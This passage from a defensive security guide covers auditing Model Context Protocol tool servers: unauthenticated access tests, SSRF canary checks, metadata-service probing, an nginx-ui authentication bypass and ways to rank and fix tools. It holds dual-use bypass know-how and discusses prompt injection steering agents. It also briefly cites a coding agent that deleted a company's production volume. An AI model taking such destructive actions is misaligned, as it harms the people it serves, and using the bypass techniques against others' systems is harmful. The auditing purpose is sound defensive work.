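The auditor needs all the firewall rules, which may be on the machine, in the cloud account and at the edge of the office network. The proxy's configuration shows which paths lead to the server and which of them require a login. The Model Context Protocol specification advises developers who want their servers to support the oldest clients to keep the old transport's two endpoints alongside the new one, so a login rule for `/mcp` may not cover `/sse` or `/messages`.

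The most useful finding at this stage is a mismatch between the configuration and the network diagram. For example, if Docker publishes port 8080 on every interface but the diagram shows only the proxy, the diagram is accurate only if a firewall rule blocks outside access to that port. If the auditor can't find that rule, port 8080 is the first thing to test.

### Three places and three requests

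The auditor tests incoming access from three places, because different rules apply to each:

- **The internet.** The request should come from a connection that has nothing to do with the company, such as a phone's mobile data with the VPN off. An office connection may have an address that the firewall trusts.
- **The staff network.** An ordinary employee's laptop is better than an administrator's, which may have access to networks that other staff cannot reach.
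- **A neighbouring workload.** This is another container or machine in the same cluster or subnet. Many firewalls filter traffic entering a subnet but not traffic within it, so an attacker who has taken over one workload may be able to call the tools next door.

From each place, the auditor sends an opening request, a request for the tool list and one harmless call, all without credentials. The auditor should try two opening requests, because the right one depends on which protocol revision the server uses. According to the Model Context Protocol change log, servers on the current revision must answer a new request, `server/discover`, which clients may skip. Older servers still expect the `initialize` handshake. They will be around for a while, because updating the software kit doesn't necessarily change the protocol a server uses. According to Model Context Protocol's guide to the TypeScript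 kit, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a server built the usual way keeps using the 2025 protocol until its developer opts in to the new one.

This command asks a server on the current revision for its tool list:

```bash
curl -q -sS -i --noproxy '*' --max-time 10 \
  http://sup-web-01:8080/mcp \
  -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -H 'Accept: application/json, text/event-stream' \
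  -H 'MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28' \
  -H 'Mcp-Method: tools/list' \
  -d '{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/list",
       "params":{"_meta":{
         "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
         "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
           {"name":"audit","version":"1"},
         "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}'
```

The `-q` option makes `curl` ignore its saved settings, which might otherwise add a credential without the auditor noticing. The `--noproxy '*'` option stops `curl` from sending the request through a company proxy, which would change where the request comes from.

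A successful opening handshake doesn't prove that a service has a valid tool interface. Zhou and colleagues found one false positive in their sample of 100, a service that answered the handshake plausibly but had no such interface. A tool list doesn't prove that the tools work without a credential either, since some servers show the list to anyone and check credentials only when a tool is called.

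The harmless call should be one the tool's owner has approved. For `read_page`, it could fetch the public canary. For `query_invoices`, it could ask for invoices in a state that doesn't exist, which returns no rows. For a tool that runs commands, printing a fixed word is enough, and the tests in *Exposed by Design* went no further. If every tool on a server changes something, the owner can add a temporary tool that returns a fixed phrase, as long as it passes through the same login check as the others.

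Each test also needs a control, which is the same request with a valid credential. If only the request with the credential succeeds, the credential made the difference. If both fail, the request may be malformed or the server may be down, and the auditor has learned nothing about access. It is also worth repeating the call with the credential of an employee who shouldn't have access to the data, because some of the agents NVIDIA tested used another person's access rights to answer any authorised user.

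### Refusals that have nothing to do with credentials

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to refuse requests for several reasons other than missing credentials, and an auditor could mistake these refusals for a login check. The table shows how to interpret the most common replies to a request sent without credentials.

| Reply | Likely reason | Evidence of a login check? |
|---|---|---|
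| 401 | The server wants a credential | Yes, for this request |
| 403 | Missing rights, a blocked address or an `Origin` header that the server rejects | Unclear; compare with the control |
| 400 with error −32022 | The server does not support this protocol version | No |
| 400 with error −32020 | A required header is missing or does not match the message | No |
| 404 with error −32601 | The server does not know this method | No |
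| 405 | The request used GET or DELETE where only POST works | No |
| 200 | The server processed the request | Read the body, which may still contain an error |

In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the version error lists the versions the server supports, so the auditor can choose one and resend the request. Any of these replies also shows that something at that address is responding, which contradicts a claim that nobody can connect.

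### A refused handshake and an accepted call

A server may require a login to open a connection but not for the tool calls that follow. One example is nginx-ui, a program for managing the web server nginx. NVD's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the `/mcp` endpoint, which opened a connection, required a login. The `/mcp_message` endpoint, which carried the tool calls, checked only whether the caller's address was on a list of permitted addresses. That list was empty by default, and nginx-ui allowed every address when the list was empty. The tools could rewrite nginx's configuration and restart it.

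An auditor who tested only `/mcp` would have recorded a refusal and missed the flaw. A request to `/mcp_message` could also have misled them, because it might well have failed without a session ID. In the attack that Pluto Security published, the researchers got a session ID by opening `/mcp` with the server's secret, then sent calls to `/mcp_message` from another machine with the ID but not the secret. These steps prove that the second endpoint did not check for a login, but they do not fully support NVD's description, in which any attacker on the network can use every tool without authentication. Pluto also cites two security companies that report attackers exploiting the flaw, which suggests that lacking the secret did not hinder attackers much.

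The case suggests a better test for any server that uses sessions. The auditor opens a session with a valid credential, then sends the harmless call with the session ID but without the credential. If the call works, the server checks the credential only at the start of the session. This breaks the Model Context Protocol, whose June 2025 revision already required authorization in every HTTP request, even within one session. Grafana's server accepted made-up session IDs, which is a reason to try an invented ID too.

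The nginx-ui maintainers fixed the flaw by adding the login check to the second endpoint. They also added an automatic test that sends both endpoints a request without credentials and checks that each returns a 403. NVD's entry lists versions up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable, but Pluto examined the source code and concluded that 2.3.4 already contains the fix. A company running either version can test its own copy by sending the second endpoint a request without credentials and checking for a 403.

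Under the current revision, a refused opening request is even weaker evidence that the server will refuse a tool call. According to the Model Context Protocol versioning page, the server "accepts or rejects each request independently", and a client may send a tool call without any opening request. During an upgrade, a company may also run two sets of code behind one address. The TypeScript guide shows how to send old-style requests to an existing handler and new-style requests to a new one, so a developer could easily add a login check to only one of them.

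The guide also mentions a front end that answers the new opening request with 403 but would let the old handshake through. The official client sensibly reports an authorization failure and does not try the old handshake, so an auditor who relies on it will record "refused" for a server that an older client can use.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol repeats the method and tool name in the headers, and the protocol's announcement suggests that gateways can use them to authorise calls. A gateway that does this checks the header, while the server acts on the body. To test such a gateway, the auditor should send a call whose header names a permitted tool and whose body names a different, harmless one that the gateway ought to block. The specification requires the server to reject the mismatch with error −32020. Older revisions have no such rule, so the specification recommends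 that gateways reject requests that declare an older version or none. The auditor should repeat the test with an older version in the header.

### Outgoing connections from the process and through the tool

The auditor tests each outgoing connection twice, first from the tool server's own process or container and then through the tool. The first test shows whether the network permits the connection. The second shows whether a caller can get the tool to make it, since the tool may filter addresses that the network allows.

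In the first run, `curl` has to use the same network and account as the tool server. `docker exec` does this if the container includes `curl`. If it doesn't, the auditor can run `curl` from the host inside the container's network:

```bash
PID=$(docker inspect -f '{{.State.Pid}}' support-mcp)
sudo nsenter -t "$PID" -n curl -q -sS --max-time 5 \
  http://10.20.0.15/t/0412
```

This version has two weaknesses. It looks up names with the host's settings rather than the container's, and it runs under a different account, which matters if the firewall has rules for particular accounts. The auditor should also check whether the tool server sends requests through a web proxy, because `curl` must use the same proxy for a fair comparison.

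In the second run, the auditor calls the tool directly with a valid credential and a canary's address as the argument. Asking an assistant to call the tool is less reliable, because the model may change the address or refuse the call, and a refusal does not show how the tool behaves. Tenable similarly warns its reviewers not to count a model's refusal to examine code as "a clean bill of health".

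Both runs try the same destinations, although the redirect is mainly a test of the tool:

1. The public canary, which should work for a tool that reads web pages. If it doesn't, the auditor can't interpret the other results.
2. The internal canary, by its private IPv4 address.
3. A page on the public canary that redirects to the internal one.
4. A name in the company's own domain that resolves to the internal canary's private address.
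5. The internal canary's IPv6 address.

The third and fourth destinations test how thorough a filter is. Syed (2026) points out in *MCP Security Considerations*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, that blocking the metadata service's literal address is not enough. A redirect can get around the block, and so can a name that resolves to a public address when the filter checks it and to a private one when the tool connects, which is another form of DNS rebinding.

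The auditor's hostname always resolves to the same private address, so it exposes filters that check only the text of the URL, but not filters vulnerable to DNS rebinding. A reviewer can usually identify that vulnerability from the code, by seeing whether the tool connects to the address it just checked or looks the hostname up again.

IPv6 needs its own test because many firewalls keep separate rules for it, and a filter's list of private addresses may contain only IPv4 ranges. Rhumb's *MCP fetch tools need egress policy before they need better prompts* (2026), a vendor's checklist, recommends that developers classify every address a name resolves to. This matters for IPv6 because one name can have a public IPv4 address and a private IPv6 address.

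### Checking the metadata service without taking credentials

For the metadata service, an auditor needs to know only whether it answers. This command, which runs in the container's network, asks for the root page, throws the content away and prints the status code:

```bash
curl -q -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' \
  --noproxy '*' --max-time 3 http://169.254.169.254/
```

Any status code other than `000` means something answered. On Amazon's cloud, a machine that accepts only IMDSv2 usually returns 401 because the request has no session token. A result of `000` means no HTTP reply arrived, which could be because of a block or a fault. The auditor then requests the same root page through the tool and records only whether the tool returned anything.

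The status code and the cloud account's settings are enough to judge whether a caller could obtain credentials. The settings show whether the machine has a role, whether it accepts IMDSv1 and what its hop limit is. The auditor doesn't request a session token or open the path to the role's credentials, so no live secret ends up in a terminal or a report. If the owner disputes the conclusion, the auditor can have a canary imitate the metadata service, as Fogel's team did.

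### An invented set of results

Suppose the tests of `support-mcp` produced the following results. None of the incoming requests included credentials. The predictions come from the README and the network diagram, which also shows the container as isolated from internal systems.

| Test | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet to login proxy, all three requests | Refused | 401 each time | Confirmed |
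| Internet to port 8080 | No connection | Timeout; no packet arrived at `sup-web-01` | Confirmed |
| Staff laptop to port 8080, `server/discover` | No connection | 400 | Contradicted |
| Staff laptop to port 8080, tool list after `initialize` | No connection | Lists `read_page` | Contradicted |
| Staff laptop to port 8080, harmless call | No connection | Canary's phrase returned | Contradicted |
| Neighbouring container to port 8080, harmless call | No connection | Canary's phrase returned | Contradicted |
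| Container to public canary | Connects | Canary record | Confirmed |
| Container to internal canary | Blocked | Canary record | Contradicted |
| Container to metadata service | Blocked | 401 | Contradicted |
| Tool to public canary | Connects | Canary record | Confirmed |
| Tool to internal canary, by IPv4 address | Blocked | "Address not allowed"; no record | Confirmed |
| Tool to internal canary, by redirect | Blocked | Records at both canaries | Contradicted |
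| Tool to internal canary, by name | Blocked | "Address not allowed"; no record | Confirmed |
| Tool to internal canary, by IPv6 address | Blocked | "Network unreachable"; no record | Undecided |
| Tool to metadata service | Blocked | "Address not allowed" | Confirmed |

The proxy works, since it refused all three requests and the control with a valid login succeeded. The requests to port 8080 timed out, and a packet capture on `sup-web-01` recorded nothing from the auditor's phone, so something stopped them before they reached the machine. The timeout alone would have been weak evidence of this.

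The laptop's first request returned a 400 because the server doesn't support the new protocol. That response could be mistaken for a refusal, but when the auditor switched to `initialize`, the server listed its tool and ran it. Anyone on the staff network, or anyone who controls the neighbouring container, can therefore bypass the login proxy.

In the outgoing tests, the container reached both the internal canary and the metadata service, so the network does not isolate it at all. Only the tool's own filter keeps callers out of the internal network. The filter blocked the private address and the name, but it checks only the first URL, and the tool then follows redirects anywhere. A caller who controls any public web page can therefore redirect the tool to internal pages and read them.

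The operating system, not the filter, returned "Network unreachable". The container currently has no IPv6 route, so the test doesn't show how the filter treats IPv6 addresses, and the result could change once someone turns IPv6 on.

The tool blocked a direct request to the metadata service, but given the redirect result, a redirect would probably reach it. The 401 suggests that the machine requires a session token. A caller probably can't get one through `read_page`, which lets the caller choose only the address. Other code in the container might be able to, depending on the hop limit. The role's credentials are therefore probably safe from this tool for now, because of a setting on the machine rather than anything in the tool.

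If the tool had reached the internal canary but the container had not, the container test might have run in the wrong place. Alternatively, the tool might have passed its requests to another machine, such as a hosted browser, which the audit would then have to include. The source address in the canary's log usually shows which explanation is correct.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Settings, logs and live tests answer different questions, so an audit that relies on one of them will have gaps.

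| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | What the rules should permit, for every address and port at once | Rules that never took effect, rules elsewhere that override them, and forgotten tunnels |
| Traffic logs | That a real connection took place, and how often | Routes that nobody has used yet, connections that no device logs, and usually what the call did |
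| Live tests | That a particular request worked from a particular place at a particular time | Every place, time and request that the auditor did not try |

Reading settings is the only practical way to cover a large network, because nobody can send a test request from every machine to every port. Settings are also the easiest evidence to misread, as with the Docker rules that take effect before ufw's. Logs can reveal callers that the auditor would not have thought to imitate. If the log of `support-mcp` shows daily calls from the marketing department's build server, the auditor learns that the build server can reach `support-mcp` and also that it depends on it.

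In a live test, one successful call without a credential proves that the tool is open to callers in that position, even if its configuration files indicate otherwise. Because a failed call proves only that one attempt failed, an auditor who claims that nobody can reach a tool needs failed tests from several places, settings that explain the failures, and logs without any unexpected callers.

### Inferring access from a slow reply

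Indirect evidence can be much weaker than direct evidence. *Exposed by Design* inferred SSRF from a slow reply by epwforge, a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any address. The metadata address took 11.9 seconds, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that cloud credentials were accessible.

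The delay is good evidence that the tool handled the two addresses differently, and it makes it unlikely that a filter immediately rejected the metadata address. But it doesn't provide much evidence that the metadata service answered, because that service is normally fast, and a machine may wait many seconds before giving up on an address where nothing answers.

Suppose that 2% of servers that can reach the metadata service would take that long to reply, and that 40% of servers whose requests vanish would. The delay is then 20 times as likely if the request vanished, so an auditor who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of access at about 5%. These percentages are made up and the true ones are unknown, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the delay evidence of access.

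The baseline doesn't help much, because the paper describes it in two ways. The method and case study describe a request to a non-routable destination, one with no network path to it, while the ethics section describes a "benign" request. If the destination was non-routable, the baseline request failed immediately while the machine kept waiting for the metadata address, which would also happen if a firewall silently discarded the second request. If the destination was an ordinary page, the baseline shows only that ordinary pages load quickly.

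The paper's general rule is that a delay of more than five seconds over the baseline confirms SSRF. Padilla set that threshold by experience, and his only example is the epwforge case, so that case can't independently support the rule. He lists 29 servers with SSRF but doesn't separate out those identified by timing alone.

He had good reason to stop there, because the servers belonged to other people and retrieving metadata from them could have exposed their credentials. He was probably right about the underlying flaw, since the fix was to restrict the tool to approved sites. His only unsupported inference was that a slow reply meant the credentials were accessible.

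A company testing its own server can check the status code from inside the container and send the tool to a canary, so it doesn't have to infer anything from a delay. A canary record with the right path, time and source address for the tool server shows that the request arrived, however long the reply took. The source address matters because other software also opens links. If the auditor pastes a test URL into a chat, for example, the chat program may fetch a preview and create a record unrelated to the tool. A canary that also answers name lookups will log those separately, and a lookup without a web request shows only that something resolved the name.

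### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Access tests should run from the same place on the network as the users or tools they represent. An auditor who tests from `sup-web-01` itself learns nothing about the firewall, because the requests never cross it. A laptop on the administrators' VPN may have more access than ordinary staff do, and a machine on the guest Wi-Fi may have less. For outgoing connections, the same mistake is running `curl` on the host instead of in the container. Every result should therefore include the source address as the receiving machine saw it, so that readers can check it against the expected address.

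Owners often prefer that an auditor test a copy of the server, which is reasonable for tests that might change data. But the copy may differ from production by having no cloud role, a stricter firewall, newer dependencies or a token that production lacks. Before relying on the copy, the auditor should compare its container image, start command, environment variable names, network and role with those of the live server. The opening request, the tool list, a read-only call and the canary tests are usually safe to run on the live server too.

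A request can time out because a firewall discarded it, but also because the server was starting up or overloaded, or because its reply got lost. Before recording a timeout as a block, an auditor should repeat the request alongside a control request that should succeed, and look for the packets on the receiving machine. Similarly, when the TypeScript client's opening request to an HTTP server times out, the client reports a timeout rather than treating the server as one that uses an older protocol.

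In outgoing tests, the canary's log takes precedence over the tool's report. Suppose `read_page` returns "timed out" after ten seconds, but the internal canary logged the request. The connection worked in at least one direction, so the auditor should record it in the table as successful. If the canary has no record of the request and no firewall entry explains the timeout, the auditor should write "unknown" and test again.

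## Ranking the tools by what was measured

An audit of 40 tool servers may find dozens of contradicted claims, too many to address at once. A sensible order for addressing them depends mainly on what a call to each tool can do and who can cause one. The ranking below combines these two factors in one number. It is an illustration, not an established method, and nobody has checked it against real attacks.

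### Two scales from 0 to 3

P, for power, is the strongest authority a call can use, whether from configured credentials, ambient credentials the call can reach, or internal services that require no password. E, for exposure, is how open the tool is to callers, including outsiders whose text can steer an agent with access to it. If several descriptions fit, the highest level applies.

| Level | P: the worst a call can do | E: who can cause a call |
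|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that a stranger couldn't do without the tool | One named person or program, through an agent that reads no one else's text |
| 1 | Read or change low-value material that somebody can easily restore | A known group whose logins the server checks, through an agent that reads only staff's text |
| 2 | Read internal data, or change important records that somebody can restore | Anyone on the internal network, without a login; or outsiders whose text the agent reads, such as a ticket or web page |
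| 3 | Do lasting damage, such as moving money, disclosing customers' data or deleting production systems, or obtain a credential that can | Anyone on the internet, by calling the tool or chatting with an agent that holds it |

The priority is P × E, which runs from 0 to 9.

Outsiders' text counts as 2 because a model may ignore the instructions in it, whereas a direct call runs. That is a judgement, and a company whose agent reads strangers' emails all day could justify a 3. For comparison, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that studies software flaws, publishes a scale called *System Exposure*. Its levels are small, controlled and open, and "open" means the internet or another network where nobody can plausibly restrict access.

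A limit lowers P only if something outside the agent enforces it, so an instruction telling the agent to ask first doesn't lower P. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody else has to decide. If a bank holds every payment until a second person releases it, a payments tool has less power than its credential alone would give it.

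### Six tools before and after testing

An invented company has six tools, which their documentation describes as follows:

- The **document converter** turns the company's own policy documents into plain text. It needs no credential, and staff reach it through a login proxy.
- The **monitoring API** lets the on-call engineers' agent read charts and logs, using a token labelled "viewer".
- The **database tool** lets eight planners change and delete stock records that the company could not fully restore.
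- The **payments tool** lets four people in finance pay up to €5,000 without a second approval, from a list of suppliers that they maintain.
- The **issue tracker** tool adds comments and labels to public bug reports, which anyone can write.
- The **sandboxed shell** runs commands for a coding agent that reads public web pages. Its container is disposable and has no secrets and no network access.

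The auditor scores each tool from this documentation and again after testing.

| Tool | From documentation | From tests |
|---|---|---|
| Document converter | 0 × 1 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Monitoring API | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Database tool | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Payments tool | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Issue tracker | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Sandboxed shell | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The converter moves from last place to joint first. P is 3 because the metadata service responded to requests made through the tool, the machine still accepted IMDSv1, and the machine's cloud role could delete the company's backups. The converter's port was also open to the whole staff network, so anyone on that network could bypass the login proxy.

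Despite its label, the monitoring token belonged to an administrator account that could delete production monitoring and its history. The server also answered requests from a staff laptop that sent no credential. For the other four tools, the test results matched the documentation. This example is deliberately dramatic, and a real audit may not move any tool this far in the ranking.

### How much one fact can change

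The converter's score depends heavily on facts about the machine it runs on. This table changes one fact at a time.

| What the tests find | P × E |
|---|---|
| The original result | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| The port is open to the internet as well | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Only the login proxy can reach the port | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| The role can only read a few low-value files | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| No ambient credential is within reach | 0 × 2 = 0 |

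The last row applies if the machine has no role, or if it accepts only IMDSv2 and callers can choose only the address. It also assumes that the converter can't reach any internal service that works without a password. The converter's code is the same in all five rows, so an administrator could move the tool from 0 to 6 just by attaching a role to the machine, and the tool's owner might never hear about the change.

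CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* describes a similar effect for software flaws. An effective firewall rule can change a system's exposure from open to controlled, which may lower the priority enough that no further action is needed. CERT/CC adds the condition that the organisation must also control changes to its firewall rules. A low score that depends on one rule is valid only while that rule stays in place, so the auditor should record the deciding fact next to the score.

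### What the multiplication gets wrong

The weakest part of this ranking is that it multiplies ordinal levels, which have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 2 is worse than level 1, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined on such scales, and that the mistake would be obvious to anyone who tried to multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity". In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones, who created the FAIR method of risk analysis, accepts ordinal ratings themselves but makes the same objection to multiplying them.

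Ordinal ratings can reverse the true order. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, in which one leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another loses ten pounds once a week. A US military risk table would arguably rate the frequent leak "medium" and the weekly one "high", although the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

P × E could go wrong in the same way. The database tool, at 3, ranks above the issue tracker, at 2. If the levels of E were numbered 0, 1, 4 and 9 instead, the issue tracker would score 4 and rank above the database tool. The definitions give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

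This objection does not affect the converter's change in rank. According to the documentation, no tool was lower than the converter on either scale, and after the tests none was higher on either. Any positive numbers that keep the levels in order will therefore rank it last before testing and joint first afterwards. An auditor can rank one tool above another without arithmetic if the first is at least as high on both scales and higher on one. Only the remaining pairs, such as the database tool and the issue tracker, require judgement.

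Those harder pairs may be common, because companies usually restrict the tools they know to be powerful. A high P therefore tends to come with a low E, at least on paper. Krisper reports Cox's finding that when two factors move in opposite directions, a risk table can do worse than random guessing. The middle of the ranking is therefore the least reliable part.

Very different tools can also tie, because the sixteen combinations of P and E produce only seven scores. A tool that scores 3 could be the payments tool or a comment tool that anyone on the internet can call. The levels are wide too, since P = 3 would cover both a payment limit of €5,000 and one of €5 million.

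Krisper would replace such scales with estimated ranges for how often each loss might happen and how much it might cost. That would be better if the figures existed. A company can probably estimate what losing its stock records would cost, but there is so little public evidence on how often attackers call exposed tool servers that the range for frequency would be very wide. The effort may be justified before an expensive decision, such as replacing a payment system, but it seems excessive for deciding which of 40 tools to review first.

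A decision table is an easier way to avoid the arithmetic, because people decide in advance how to respond to each combination. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft for flaws in agents, has a table with 27 rows. Each row combines the evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the agent's autonomy and the harm that a compromise could do, and leads to one of four outcomes from "defer" to "immediate". None of the three inputs records who can call the tool, which is a serious gap for this purpose. A table for P and E would need 16 cells, which a security team could fill in during one meeting.

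### Harm that scores zero

When the two scores are multiplied, a zero on either scale makes the result zero, however high the other score is. Krisper lists this as a defect of any multiplied scale that includes zero, because a real risk should never be scored as zero.

A tool with P = 0 gives the agent no authority, but it can still do harm. An exchange-rate tool that reads a public website needs no credential, yet a false rate could lead a purchasing agent to accept a bad price. A tool server with no keys can also put instructions for the model into its tool descriptions.

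When E = 0, the score does not account for the risk of accidents. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production volume did so without an attacker's involvement. A tool that only one careful engineer can call would score 3 × 0 = 0, even if a single mistaken call could destroy the company's data.

Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 removes the zeros, but it doesn't measure the missing harm, and in the six-tool example it leaves the order unchanged. It is better to list every tool that scores 0 separately and have the owner state, for each one, what would happen if it returned something false and what the worst result of a mistaken call would be.

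### Tools that share an agent

Scores for single tools also don't measure what an agent can do with several of them. Suppose the company gives one agent both the issue tracker and the database tool, which score 2 and 3 separately. The combination scores 3 × 2 = 6, because anyone who writes a bug report can try to steer an agent that can delete stock records.

The auditor can catch this by scoring each agent as well as each tool. The agent's P is the worst its tools can do together, and its E is the highest level at which anyone can influence what it reads. An open port on one tool doesn't raise the agent's E, because a stranger who calls the converter directly isn't talking to the agent.

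A combination of tools can be worse than any one of them, so taking the highest P among them is not enough. OpenAI notes that access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages outside creates a path for disclosure, and that a shell with unrestricted outgoing connections can get around higher-level controls. For example, if the payments tool's own code enforces the €5,000 limit, a shell that can read the same credential and connect to the bank can bypass that limit. A page reader such as `read_page` can complete a disclosure path even if it scores 0 by itself.

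Two tools that share a password are connected even if no agent holds both tools, because the password is as exposed as the most open server that uses it. The database tool's score of 3 × 1 would be misleading if a forgotten copy of the tool used the same password and accepted connections from the whole office.

Security teams have the same trouble with ordinary software flaws. *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026) describes a flaw in an internet-facing IBM web server and another in the Windows login system. Each would get a relaxed deadline under current US federal rules, but together they could form a path from the internet to control of a company's Windows network. Verma and Hindman work for Securin, which sells software for finding such paths. They derive this one from the attack techniques associated with each flaw and do not report that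 anybody has used it. Even so, risks rated separately can combine into a larger one, and this is easier to act on for agents, because a configuration file often lists which tools an agent has.

### Why severity scores give a different order

Many companies already rank security work by CVSS, the scale on which Grafana's two destination flaws scored 8.6 and 9.1. A CVSS base score describes a flaw in software, so it is the same for every company that runs that software. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the national vulnerability database, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

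CVSS has optional environmental metrics, which adjust the score to a particular deployment. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that only the organisation using the software can supply them. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that base scores alone lack the context many security programmes need. An auditor who has measured a tool's credentials and network position has the information the environmental metrics require.

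But a flaw gets a CVSS score only after someone reports it. The converter fetches addresses by design, and an administrator chose the monitoring API's token, so people might not report either one as a flaw. The two tools tied for first in the tested ranking, yet both could be missing from a list that a company sorts by CVSS.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, has tried to adapt CVSS to agents with a scheme called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. (CERT/CC's draft table shares the name.) It starts from the CVSS base score B and adds part of the distance to 10:

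**AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M**

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the danger is theoretical. M is 1 without effective protection and 0.67 with strong, tested protection. For a demonstrated flaw with B = 6, F = 5 and no protection, the score is 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 7.9.

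Only one of the ten factors concerns the power of the tools. Its value is 0 for read-only tools, and documentation would describe a converter as read-only. Raising that factor from 0 to 1 after a test would add less than 0.4 to the score above. OWASP tells assessors to count the other systems an agent can reach when they set B, so a careful assessor could include the cloud role there. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or reading much into their decimals. By default, protection counts as absent until somebody has validated it.

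In June, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed federal agencies to rank patches by four criteria: whether the asset is exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Verma and Hindman observe that three of these describe the flaw and only exposure describes the organisation. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the exposure criterion covers assets that people can reach from outside the agency's network. The invented converter, open to every employee but not to the internet, would count as unexposed.

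### Where to start before any testing

A company that has tested nothing can't yet use the second column of the six-tool table, and the first column would mislead it. Until a test shows otherwise, it can give a networked server at least E = 2, and give a URL fetcher the P of the most powerful role or internal service that its machine might reach. These defaults are a milder version of a rule in the federal directive. According to Automox, which sells patching software, an agency that can't prove an asset is hidden from the public has to treat it as exposed. Applied to every untested tool, that rule would give each one E = 3, so the ranking would barely separate them.

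OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs begins with an inventory and then ranks deployments by potential impact. For tools, it makes sense to check the most open ones before the most powerful ones, because a single request can settle whether strangers can get in. With an inventory in hand, a reasonable first pass is:

1. **Anything that might be on the internet.** Call every known public address from outside, without a credential. If a tool that can run commands, move money or delete data answers, its owner should shut it off before the audit continues.
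2. **Servers on shared machines and internal networks.** Call each one from an ordinary staff laptop, starting with those whose credentials can do lasting damage.
3. **URL fetchers on machines with a cloud role or a route to internal systems.** Send each one to an internal canary and check the metadata service.
4. **Agents that read outsiders' text.** List everything each one holds, and look for a tool that can do lasting damage or for private data together with a way to send it out.
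5. **Powerful tools with a small, known group of callers.** Check their effective permissions with the issuer, and look for other copies of their credentials.
6. **stdio tools on one person's machine.** Start with those that inherit a full set of environment variables or cached logins.

The order is rough, and an owner's warning that something looks wrong should override it. A tool that belongs to several groups goes in the earliest one. The invented converter would fall in the second group because it is a networked server that staff use. The request from a staff laptop would reveal its open port, and the canary test in the third group would follow.

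## Correcting the findings and repeating the audit

The ranking determines which finding to repair first, but the right repair depends on what the test found. For example, requiring a login keeps strangers out of a tool but doesn't limit where the tool can connect. A firewall rule can limit outgoing connections, but the tool's password still permits everything it did before. Every control leaves some risk and usually breaks something, and the tool's owner should know about both before agreeing to it.

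### Caller authentication for open tools

In the invented tests of `support-mcp`, a staff laptop and a neighbouring container both called the tool without a credential, because only the proxy required a login. The tool server should check its callers' credentials itself. A firewall rule that admits only the proxy to port 8080 is worth adding too. It is quicker to set up and would also have stopped both calls, but it would not protect the server if somebody opened another route to it.

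Authentication doesn't stop injected text from steering an authorised employee's agent, and the system behind the tool may still see only one shared account.

Turning the check on breaks every program that has been calling the port directly, including some the owner doesn't know about. Two weeks of traffic logs should reveal most of them. Somebody then has to issue, renew and revoke tokens for those programs. If nobody has that job, the programs may well end up sharing one token that never expires.

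### Destination limits for URL fetchers

A URL fetcher needs both a list of approved destinations in the tool and a network rule that limits outgoing traffic. The tool's filter can distinguish between websites and return a clear error, but the filter in `support-mcp` missed a redirect. A network rule applies to the connection itself, regardless of how the tool got the address.

Suppose that the container has a Docker network to itself, 172.20.0.0/24, and that the company's internal systems have addresses beginning with 10. These two rules on the host block new connections to those systems and all traffic to the metadata service:

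```bash
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -s 172.20.0.0/24 -d 10.0.0.0/8 \
  -m conntrack --ctstate NEW -j DROP
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -s 172.20.0.0/24 \
  -d 169.254.169.254 -j DROP
```

Without the `NEW` condition, the first rule would also discard the server's replies to the login proxy. The rule may still block the tool's name lookups if the company's name server has an address beginning with 10, in which case that server needs an exception. The rules cover only IPv4 and are lost when the machine restarts unless somebody saves them.

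The document converter from the ranking example handles only the company's own documents, so it would still do its job if it could reach only two or three approved hosts. The same restriction would make `read_page` useless, because it has to read whatever pages customers mention. For that tool, the best compromise is probably to block internal addresses and leave the public web open, though injected instructions could still make the agent send data out.

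Attackers can also work around outbound rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which direct outgoing connections failed. The attackers, who Microsoft believes had help from an AI framework, set up a relay inside the network and took data out through webhook and notification services. An outbound rule on one machine therefore gives little protection if that machine can connect to another that has no such rule. A list of approved destinations also shouldn't include services that can forward messages to any recipient.

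### Removing or narrowing cloud roles

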